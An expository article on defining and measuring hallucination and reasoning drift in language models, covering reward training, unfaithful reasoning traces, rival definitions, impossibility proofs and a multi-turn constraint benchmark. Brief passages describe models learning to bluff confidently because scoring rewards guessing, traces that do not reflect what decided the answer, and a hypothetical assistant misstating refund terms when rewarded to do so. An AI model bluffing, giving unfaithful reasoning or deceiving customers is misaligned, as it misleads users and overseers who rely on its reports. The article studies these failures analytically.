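# Defining and Testing Hallucination and Drift in Language Model Reasoning

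## Fluency, consistency and grounding in model reasoning

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. These steps can read well and agree with one another even when they rest on a false premise, nonexistent evidence, or a version of the task that omits something the user asked for. Researchers call generated content *hallucination* when it is false or lacks support from whatever the task takes as its standard, though definitions differ. *Coherence drift* has no settled technical meaning, but it covers reasoning that stays fluent and mostly consistent with itself while departing from its premises, evidence or earlier commitments.

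Testing for hallucination and drift raises three questions: what the terms mean, why fluency and consistency can hide these failures, and what an evaluator can measure. The answers to all three depend on how the model generates text.

### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns every possible next token wᵢ a probability given all the tokens before it, written P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎). The software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. Once "all" is added to the text, "the" becomes the most likely next token, at 0.77. The model's output becomes part of its input, alongside the user's words, so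 if the third sentence of an answer contains an invented number, that number is part of the input when the model generates the tenth.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across an enormous corpus and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections after each error. Jurafsky and Martin point out how much a network can learn from this alone. To complete "The square root of 4 is" correctly, it has to give "2" a high probability. It may also learn to give "he" a high probability after "The professor said that". True continuations are often probable, which is why models get so much right, but the step that picks a token doesn't separately check whether the continuation is true. A system with web search or a calculator can add outside material to the context, and the model then continues the longer text in the same way.

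### Reasoning traces and rewarded answers

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the visible text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The model generates it token by token, like its other text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two responses to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without a reasoning stage answered "sugar cube", arguing, for example, that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra text helped, but the sugar cube answer also came with a neat, numbered justification for every line of the riddle.

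At first, researchers obtained traces mainly with prompts such as "Let's think step by step". Long traces became standard with a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and a final number. A short program then extracts that number and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77, the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the working. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first models trained successfully with this method on a large scale.

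DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published the recipe. For each question the developers sampled 16 responses from a precursor model, R1-Zero. Each response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for placing the reasoning between the required tags. No reward depended on what the reasoning contained. The algorithm then scored each response against its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

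If all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer, each of those four scores about +1.7 and each of the other 12 about −0.6. Training then makes the four more likely and the 12 less likely. A response that reached the right answer through a false step gets the same +1.7 as one whose reasoning is sound. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

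R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the developers began training with thousands of examples in a conversational style and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable text. R1's traces are therefore readable partly because the model was trained to make them so, and their readability is poor evidence that the steps are sound.

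### Four properties that come apart

Reasoning is *fluent* when it is well formed and easy to read, whether or not it is true. It is *internally consistent* when its statements do not contradict one another. It is *grounded* when its claims are supported by something outside the generated text, such as a document, a fact, the state of a program or the user's instructions. Its answer is *correct* when it is the right answer to the question. To judge grounding and correctness, an evaluator needs a *reference*, meaning whatever determines whether a claim counts as true, false or unknown for the task.

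Take an invented case. A traveller has a meeting in another town at 15:00 and gives a model the timetable. Trains leave at 9:30, 11:30 and 12:30, every journey takes three hours, and the meeting is twenty minutes' walk from the station. Which is the latest train that will do? It is the 11:30, which gets the traveller to the meeting at 14:50. Now consider this response:

> The journey takes two hours, so the 12:30 train arrives at 14:30. The walk adds twenty minutes, so you would reach the meeting at 14:50, with ten minutes to spare. I would take the 12:30 train.

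The prose is clear, the arithmetic is right and no sentence conflicts with another. The journey time is wrong, so the traveller misses the start of the meeting. A different response might run:

> The 12:30 train runs only on weekdays, and the meeting is on a Saturday. That leaves the 11:30, which arrives at 14:30, in good time for the walk. Take the 11:30.

This is good advice, but the model made up the reason for rejecting the later train. Neither the timetable nor the question mentions weekdays or Saturdays.

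Inconsistency is easier to catch. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) gives the example of Nick, who has 10 apples, sells 4, eats half of the rest and buys 2 more. The response correctly works out that 3 apples remain after the meal, but then restates the total as 6, adds 2 and finishes with 8. A reader can find that error without any outside source because the response contains both numbers, but has to look at the timetable to find the error in the two-hour plan.

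| Reasoning | Fluent | Consistent | Grounded | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour journey, take the 12:30 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weekday-only train, take the 11:30 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "1230+3h late. 1130+3h=1430, +20 ok. 1130" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nick's apples | yes | no | no | no |

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach right answers through bad steps, in a setting where a program can check every step. They used iGSM, a collection of artificial school-maths problems whose generator records which quantities each calculation needs. They trained small models (124 million parameters, the size of the 2019 model GPT-2) only on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose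 to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. Just over half of those 750 traces passed every check the program could make on the text of the trace alone, including the arithmetic. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step had used the wrong quantity.

That figure is partly due to the benchmark, whose arithmetic is all modulo 23. Different quantities therefore often share a value, and a step can use the wrong one without changing the answer. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against applying the percentages to the largest models. The direction of the result is harder to dismiss, because these models were trained only on valid traces.

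Similar evidence comes from larger models reasoning in ordinary prose. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected traces from ten models on questions whose answers follow from supplied passages, and had people label 2,044 steps in 437 of those traces. Among the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed.

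### Factuality and two kinds of faithfulness

The word "grounded" doesn't specify what should support a claim. *Factuality* is whether a claim is true of the world, and *source faithfulness* is whether the evidence supplied with the task supports it. Suppose the traveller's timetable lists a three-hour journey, but the railway has since sped up its trains and the journey now takes two hours and forty-five minutes. The sentence "The journey takes three hours" is then faithful to the source but false, while "The journey takes two hours and forty-five minutes" is true but has no support in the source. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, makes the same point about a true statement from outside a designated document. Whether such a statement counts as an error depends on the task's *conflict policy*, the rule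 for which source to follow when two disagree.

*Process faithfulness* is whether the displayed reasoning reflects what determined the answer. "The 12:30 arrives too late, so take the 11:30" is true, and the timetable supports it. But the traveller may have mentioned liking the 11:30, and the model would have recommended that train whatever the timetable contained. In that case, the sentence would pass the first two tests and fail the third. Pham and colleagues note that a step can also reflect the model's actual computation and still contradict the source. The two-hour plan, for example, may accurately record a faulty calculation.

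According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. A claim that a method "improves faithfulness" means little unless readers know which kind the researchers measured.

Process faithfulness is also by far the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions drawn from these proxies can vary across tasks and models. A common proxy is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time across 486 medical questions. This suggests that the traces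 were unfaithful, though traces often repeat themselves, and the remaining steps may have contained the same information as the removed one.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reduce this problem by cutting the trace short after each token in turn and making the model answer at once. Their score averages, over all the cuts, how far the probability of the final answer lies from its value with the full trace:

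CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ ‖ p_T)

Here T is the length of the trace, pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first *k* tokens, p_T is its probability after all of them, and JS is a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. A score near zero means the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote the reasoning. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The score fell on 19 of the 40, and on 18 it ended below 0.1.

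A trace can also affect the answer without being a readable argument. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces in which they had scrambled the tokens of the opening sentences. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model never produced a valid trace, yet it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. The scrambled sentences, or the ordered steps after them, helped the model solve the problems, though it is unclear how.

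### What makes a notion testable

Brunello observes that hallucination still lacks a clear, objective, measurable definition, which makes detection hard to put into practice. A usable definition must meet at least three requirements.

Two people who apply the rule separately should get the same result. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The discount matters because most steps in most traces are sound. If two annotators each mark 90% of steps as sound, they will agree on 82% by chance, so 94% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.67. When two members of the laboratory behind Yu, Li and colleagues' survey labelled 48 traces independently, kappa was 0.86 for whether a step reused an earlier error, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.65 for unsupported premises, the failure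 in the two-hour plan. The traces were already divided into numbered steps, so the annotators did not have to decide where one step ended and the next began. Pham and colleagues, who trained their annotators for the task, report a kappa of 0.82 for the simpler choice between supported and unsupported steps.

Agreement between scorers is not enough if the measurement tracks the wrong thing. Scorers can agree almost perfectly on final answers, but the iGSM results show how little that may reveal about the steps. The second score from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, called sufficiency, is a subtler case. A separate model reads the trace, with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the model gives the same answer both times. A low score is more informative than a high one because a trace can score well with steps missing, which is why the researchers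 call the score permissive. A trace that leads plainly from a false premise to a false conclusion can also score 1, since the score doesn't require the answer to be right.

Finally, a test must have some possible result that would count against the claim. The researchers who built iGSM had noticed that their models' traces contained almost no unnecessary calculations, and took this as a sign that the models planned which quantities to compute. But every training problem asked for the last quantity in the chain, so a model that always computed towards the end of the chain would produce the same traces as one that planned. Puduppully and colleagues kept the problem texts and asked about a different quantity. If the models selected what each question needed, unnecessary steps should have stayed as rare as before. Among correctly solved 20-operation problems, the share of traces with unnecessary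 steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant material. Nearly all of these steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The result shows that the lack of unnecessary steps on the original questions was weak evidence of planning, which further tests on those questions could not have revealed. It does not show that the models never select what to compute, since most traces still had no unnecessary steps.

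## Choosing a definition of hallucination

Much of the disagreement over what counts as hallucination arises because each field that took up the word compared outputs with a different reference. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2026) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers widened it to include any part of a summary that the article did not support, even if that part was true. They distinguished *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

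The meaning shifted again with chatbots, which often answer without a source text. According to *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023), an extrinsic hallucination could be correct and even helpful background, so researchers began to keep the word for statements that were false or that nobody could verify. A true sentence that a summariser adds from general knowledge is a hallucination in the older sense but not in the newer one. By 2024 the word had enough usages that Venkit and colleagues published an audit of them, *An audit on the perspectives and challenges of hallucinations in NLP* (natural language processing). If a company reports that it has cut hallucinations by 40%, readers need to know which definition it used to understand what decreased.

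### A definition with a stated reference

Liu and colleagues don't pick one of these meanings. They ask the evaluator to state four things, and they derive the verdict from those:

- The *reference world model*, W = (S, H, R), is what the evaluator takes as true. S is the set of states the world could be in, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is the set of rules for which combinations of the two can occur.
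- The *view function*, V(W, x), picks out the part of that world that the model can see for an input x.
- The *conflict policy*, P, settles which source wins when two disagree.
- The *truth function*, T(x, c), depends on W and P. It labels each atomic claim c (a statement small enough to be true or false on its own) as true, false or unknown.

If C(y) is the set of claims that a user can observe in the output y, then:

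y is a hallucination ⇔ T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y)

An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim, so the rule is stricter for long answers. If every claim independently had a 1% chance of being false, a one-claim answer would be a hallucination 1% of the time and a hundred-claim answer 63% of the time, even though the model would be equally reliable on each claim. Anyone comparing long answers with short ones also needs the share of claims that are false.

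The rule does not use the view function, so a model can hallucinate about things it had no way to look up. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model with no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse, so the answer is a hallucination even though the view was empty. The view does matter for choosing a remedy. A search engine enlarges the model's view, which helps when the reference consists of published facts but barely helps when the reference is the state of a running program.

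Their opening example shows that changing the conflict policy can change whether a reply counts as a hallucination, even when the model, prompt and reply stay the same. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. If the reference contains both the passage and ordinary facts about the world, the conflict policy determines which takes priority. If the passage does, as it would in a reading test, the claim that Holmes has no address is false and the reply is a hallucination. If facts about the world do, as they might in a general question-answering service, both claims are true and the reply is not a hallucination.

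The short answer "221B Baker Street" gets the opposite verdicts, at least if "lives" refers to a real resident. If the evaluator reads the passage as a description of the story, "no real address" doesn't contradict it. So even with a written conflict policy, someone has to decide what each sentence is about.

### Claims labelled unknown

Suppose a user says that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The system retrieves a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that two million people live in the country. Liu and colleagues label the capital and its location false and the population unknown. They count the answer as a hallucination because of the false claims. If the model had given only the population, they would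 not have counted the answer as a hallucination, even though the model made up the number.

The survey by Yu and colleagues defines hallucination by lack of support, so whether the population figure counts as one depends on the task. If the system must answer from the retrieved page, the figure is a hallucination because the page doesn't contain it. In an open search for facts, failing to find a source doesn't show that a claim is false, so the label stays "unknown". Yu and colleagues add that "unknown" means only that the available evidence is not enough to decide, and is not a judgement in the claim's favour.

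Liu and colleagues can reach a similar verdict through one of the rules in R. In their summarisation example, this rule makes the article a complete and authoritative description of events, so every addition that the article does not support counts as false. Without some such rule, their definition would miss many of the extrinsic hallucinations it is meant to cover. However, the rule also labels some true statements false. If a summariser correctly adds that the company announced its results on a Tuesday, the truth function returns "false".

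The same choice applies to the invented claim that the traveller's 12:30 train runs only on weekdays. If the evaluator treats the timetable as complete, the claim is false. If not, the claim is unknown, and the response is scored as having no hallucinations even though its main reason is invented. For reasoning traces, it is safer to count an unsupported claim as a hallucination wherever the task required support, and to report the number of unknown claims separately everywhere else. Otherwise, a model could improve its score by replacing checkable claims with uncheckable ones.

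### Four rival accounts

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input. It treats the truth of the output separately, as factuality. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Games in Paris, and it names Tokyo. The answer is out of date, but it matches what the model learned, so it is not a hallucination. If a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true.

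This definition is appealing because it separates failures that have different remedies. Training a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge reduces hallucination but does not teach it the missing facts, which a search engine can supply. Bang and colleagues also point out that people may disagree about what is true, whereas the model's training data and input are definite.

A model's training data are definite, but evaluators outside the developer can seldom search them. HalluLens itself uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it, and tests how models handle missing knowledge by asking about things that don't exist. Under this definition, a false claim isn't a hallucination if it has support somewhere in the training data, so a web-trained model could repeat many conspiracy theories without hallucinating. The strictest version ignores truth altogether.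 *Innovation* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's mathematical framework, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. This is convenient for proofs, but it would count a newly discovered theorem as a hallucination.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead narrows the subject to *confabulations*, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if the model's answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model repeats from its training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward,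 and systematic failures of reasoning. These have different causes, and they consider it unhelpful to use a single word for all of them.

An evaluator can also check for arbitrariness without knowing the right answer, by asking the same question several times and comparing the meanings of the replies. This is the idea behind semantic entropy. The method misses errors that a model makes every time. If the model treats the traveller's three-hour journey as two hours in every sample, its answer is wrong but isn't a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when outputs are systematically bad. Confabulation is a good name for one part of the problem, but a model with a confabulation rate of zero can still give many false answers.

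Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which is close to the everyday meaning. Their distinctive claim is that models guess when they should abstain. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Most influential benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. This explains why hallucinations persist despite so much effort to remove them, and it suggests changing the scoring rules to reward abstention.

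Liu and colleagues respond with the example of a web agent whose representation of a page omits the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it reports that it is unsure how to continue. It has asserted nothing false, but the task still fails because its representation of the page is wrong. One of Kalai and colleagues' own examples also fits the diagnosis badly. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1. The question contained all the information needed, but DeepSeek-V3 lacked a good way of using it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model for the task, so their theory of errors covers more than guessing.

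Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, would drop the word "hallucination". They adopt the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit and argue that language models are indifferent to the truth of what they produce. A Language Log post about the article, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's distinction between lies and bullshit. A lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them. Bullshit need not be false, but it misrepresents what the speaker is up to. Hicks and colleagues say that the choice of words matters because it affects what policymakers and the public expect of the technology. Their argument has some merit, because a model generates its true and false sentences by the same process, and "hallucination" suggests that the process broke down only when the sentence was false.

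However, if a term applies to every output, an evaluator can't use it to separate good outputs from bad, calculate a meaningful rate or compare two models. The charge that models are indifferent to truth is also too sweeping. Kalai and colleagues reproduce data showing that, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right. Training with verifiable rewards also favours correct answers. The charge fits reasoning traces better, since those rewards don't depend on the reasoning steps.

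The three definitions that can sort outputs disagree on quite ordinary cases:

| Output | Liu: a false claim | Bang: inconsistent with data or input | Farquhar: wrong and arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats a misconception from its training data | yes | no | no |
| Always names Tokyo as the latest Games because its data end in 2023 | yes | no | no |
| Says "Paris" when asked what the Mars document states | yes, if the document wins | yes | only if the answer varies |
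| Gives KRAS G12D in some samples and G12C in others | yes, for G12D | yes, unless the data support G12D | yes, for G12D |

Liu and colleagues' scheme is the best starting point of the four for testing reasoning, because an evaluator can apply it to a single output and must state what that output is checked against. It still needs the amendment about unsupported claims. The other three definitions add questions to ask about a confirmed hallucination: whether it varies between samples, whether the training data contained it, and whether the model would have done better to abstain.

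### Whether bad logic is hallucination

*HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin et al., 2026) divides hallucinations into *data-driven* ones, which come from flawed or missing knowledge, and *reasoning-driven* ones, which come from failures during generation, such as logical missteps. It attributes 88.9% of 3,499 errors on Natural, an instruction-following benchmark, to logical missteps and 11.1% to factual inaccuracies. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it puts the logical share at 98.1%. The MATH-500 counts don't add up, because the paper lists 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual flaws among 1,985 wrong generations, which leaves 20 unaccounted for. Reasoning errors are the large majority however those 20 are classified.

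Given these percentages, almost every wrong answer on MATH-500 contains a hallucination if logical missteps count, and the hallucination rate is nearly the same as the error rate. If only factual flaws count, there are almost no hallucinations on MATH-500. Two laboratories using different definitions could therefore report very different hallucination rates for the same model on the same problems.

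Zeng and colleagues also give the split a mathematical form. They represent the right answer as a point u* in a space of meanings, the model's output as a point u, and the average of its outputs over many samples as E[u]. Then:

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

Their data-driven term is the distance from the right answer to the average output, and their reasoning-driven term is the distance from that average to a single output. The inequality holds for any model, but it separates consistent error from varying error, not factual error from logical error. If a model makes the same logical mistake in every sample, its outputs don't vary, so the mistake falls in the data-driven term. If a model's answers about sotorasib's target vary between samples, a gap in its knowledge shows up in the reasoning-driven term. The formula's distinction is therefore closer to Farquhar and colleagues' than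 to the one in the percentages.

Some definitions are broader still. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes logical inconsistencies, departures from instructions and even ethical violations. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition. They exclude *planning errors*, in which a model has a basically correct picture of the world but chooses a poor action, and *incentive errors*, in which a model may be uncertain but has learned to sound confident. In their example, a web page contains the buttons "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and an agent hallucinates by trying to click a "Submit" button that isn't there. An agent that reads the page correctly but takes a needlessly long route through it has made a planning error.

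These exclusions depend on what caused an error, so they sometimes conflict with the formal rule, which is based on the claims in the output. If a model has learned to bluff and states a false birthday, the error comes from incentives, but the birthday is still a false observable claim and counts as a hallucination under the rule. Liu and colleagues write that a model with an excellent internal picture could still hallucinate through overconfident statements. An evaluator who sees only the text can apply the rule, but usually can't identify an error's cause well enough to apply the exclusions.

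Some logical errors are hallucinations under this rule and others are not. Suppose a model reads the traveller's timetable correctly and then writes, "The journey takes three hours, so the 12:30 arrives at 14:30." The premise is right, but the inference is wrong and the step states a false arrival time, so it contains a hallucination. Now suppose the model writes, "The 11:30 is the second train on the list, so it arrives in time for the meeting." The reasoning is bad because the first claim does not support the second, but both claims are true, so the step should not count as a hallucination. It is clearest to record inference errors under their own name and add the label "hallucination" only when the step also states something false or unsupported. Yu and colleagues separate unsupported premises from invalid inferences because a person repairing the trace needs to go back to the source to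 fix a bad premise, but to the step itself to fix a bad inference.

### Hallucination and deception

A model may make the same false statement because it lacked the fact, reasoned badly, or was misrepresenting what it had found. Yu and colleagues reserve *deception* for cases with evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. They point out that a false answer is not such evidence, even if the model persists in it or contradicts itself.

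To support a strategic explanation, researchers have to change the incentives and test what information the model had access to. Suppose a booking assistant tells a customer that a refundable ticket can't be refunded. Researchers should first check whether the assistant retrieves and states the correct terms when it has no incentive to misstate them. They can then vary its instructions so that only some versions reward it for keeping refunds low. If the false statement appears mainly in those versions, ignorance is a poor explanation. Without this comparison, they should record only that the assistant made a false statement. The three wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave are also not evidence of deception. Training may have rewarded guessing, but nothing in the exchange points to a goal that the wrong dates would serve.

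### What "inevitable" means

Several papers argue that hallucination is inevitable. The best-known proof is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They model a language model as a computable function, one that some program can calculate, and require it to produce an output for every input. They represent the truth as another computable function, f, which gives exactly one correct output for each input. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

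The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in all their stages of training down the side of a table, and all possible questions along the top. A small piece of such a table, with invented answers, might be:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
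| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Truth, f | no | yes | yes |

A diagonal argument defines the true answer to each question *i*, written f(*i*), as something other than model *i*'s answer. Model 0 is then wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on for every model in the list. A second theorem shows that each model makes infinitely many errors. Because answers can be longer strings, f can differ on question *i* from the outputs of all the models up to model *i*, so each model *k* is wrong on every question from number *k* onwards. The result also holds for any single computable model, since a list can have one entry.

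The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. For every model there is *some* truth function that it gets wrong, and the proof constructs that function from the model's own answers. This doesn't show that a model must get train times or birthdays wrong. Xu and colleagues also list more natural tasks that a model with limited computing time can't do, such as writing out all 2ⁿ strings of length *n* in a two-letter alphabet. A model whose running time grows only as a power of *n* can't finish this task for large *n*. Xu and colleagues count that as hallucination, though most people would say that the model ran out of time.

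A model can also make infinitely many errors and still be wrong very rarely in use. Suppose question 0 makes up half of all the questions people ask, question 1 a quarter, question 2 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question from number 20 onwards would be wrong on about one question in a million. Suzuki and colleagues state the general point in the title of their reply to Xu and colleagues, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

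Xu and colleagues name two further limits. Their theorem covers models that learn about f only from examples of inputs and correct outputs, and they say it doesn't apply to a model that gets information from a database or another external source, as many chatbots now do. They also say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. This doesn't follow from their formal definition, which counts "I don't know" as wrong, like any other string that differs from the correct output. They deal with abstention by restricting the result to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. Cossio nevertheless bases a taxonomy on the theorems that includes ethical violations, which don't appear in the proof.

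Kalai and colleagues prove something narrower, and their result comes with a rate. They consider a base model, meaning a network after pretraining and before any further training, and assume that its training text contains no errors at all. They divide plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| members. Then they use the model as a classifier, calling a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They test this classifier on a mixture of half valid strings from the training distribution and half random errors. If it misclassifies a share m of them, the probability that the model generates an error satisfies:

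err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that put too much or too little probability on those strings could lower its training loss by rescaling their probabilities. For birthdays, the version of the bound that includes questions replaces |V|/|E| with 2/364, since each person has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. If the classifier fails on 20% of its test, the generator's error rate is therefore at least 39% minus δ.

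Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace m with something that can be counted, the *singleton rate*, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts some corrections for N training examples:

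err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

When δ = 0 and the singleton rate is 20%, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18% with a hundred million examples but less than 8% with one million.

This bound depends on calibration, which a model can lose by abstaining. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ because its training text did answer some of the questions. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot can move it away from calibration. As a counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate, they describe a system made of a fixed database of questions and answers plus a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never states a falsehood. Yet its calculator answers sums it has never seen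 before, so by Xu and colleagues' definition the system must hallucinate with respect to some function other than addition.

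## Choosing a definition of drift and measuring it

An evaluator can check a single claim for hallucination, but drift is a change over the course of a text or conversation. To measure drift, the evaluator has to choose a reference that the reasoning should stay close to and the points at which to compare them. Nobody appears to have published a definition of "coherence drift" for language model reasoning. Researchers have defined several other kinds of drift, and their definitions differ mainly in what the reasoning is compared with.

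*Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) comes closest in wording. It notes that "drift" rarely has a precise or unified meaning and redefines it as a breakdown of coherence between a system's internal organisation and its environment, but it covers adaptive systems in general rather than language models. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) comes closest in substance. It describes "visual thinking drift", in which a model answering a question about a video reasons soundly from details that aren't in the video. *Last Layer Logits to Logic* (2025) uses "logic drift" for answers that don't fit the question or the knowledge graph they should come from (a database that stores facts as links between entities). An evaluator could record either failure as hallucination, using the video or the graph as the reference.

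"Reasoning drift" has two nearly opposite meanings. *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models* uses it to mean that a model gets locked into flawed reasoning patterns, while Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, uses it to mean the distance between successive outputs. A model locked into a flawed pattern may give almost the same output every time, which would count as low drift by Jamshidi's measure.

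### Broken commitments

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, built a benchmark called DRIFT-BENCH, in which a user adds constraints over several turns and the model gives a complete answer after each one. A separate step extracts the new constraints and adds them to a *ledger*, the list of everything recorded so far. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical constraints has a solution, then makes two checks. If Lₜ is the ledger after turn *t* and Φ(Aₜ) is the model's answer written as constraints:

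contradiction: Lₜ has no solution

satisfiable drift: Lₜ has a solution, but Lₜ and Φ(Aₜ) together have none

Kawada's example is a scheduling assistant that confirms "Bob is not on Tuesday" and later puts Bob on Tuesday. To fill in the details, suppose Bob and Ana each need a day from Monday to Wednesday. The user first rules out Tuesday for Bob, then says Ana must have Monday and the two can't share a day. The ledger has a solution, with Ana on Monday and Bob on Wednesday. If the model answers "Ana Monday, Bob Tuesday", checking the ledger alone finds no error, but adding the answer leaves no solution, so this is satisfiable drift. If the ledger also contained "Bob is on Monday", no answer could satisfy it, which would be a contradiction.

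The benchmark has 816 test problems of three types: logic grids, schedules and seating plans. Each lasts four to ten turns and has about 12 constraints by the end. Kawada tested four open-weight models, whose developers have released the trained networks for anyone to run. The most accurate of the four methods, MUS-Repair, reports any detected failure to the model and lets it try again up to twice. If the ledger has no solution, the feedback includes a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of constraints that can't all hold but would have a solution if any one of them were removed. Even with this help, accuracy ranged from 30.0% to 68.7%. Kawada then classified the remaining wrong answers:

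| Model | Wrong answers | Drift | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,970 | 3,970 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,504 | 3,438 | 66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,775 | 1,774 | 1 |
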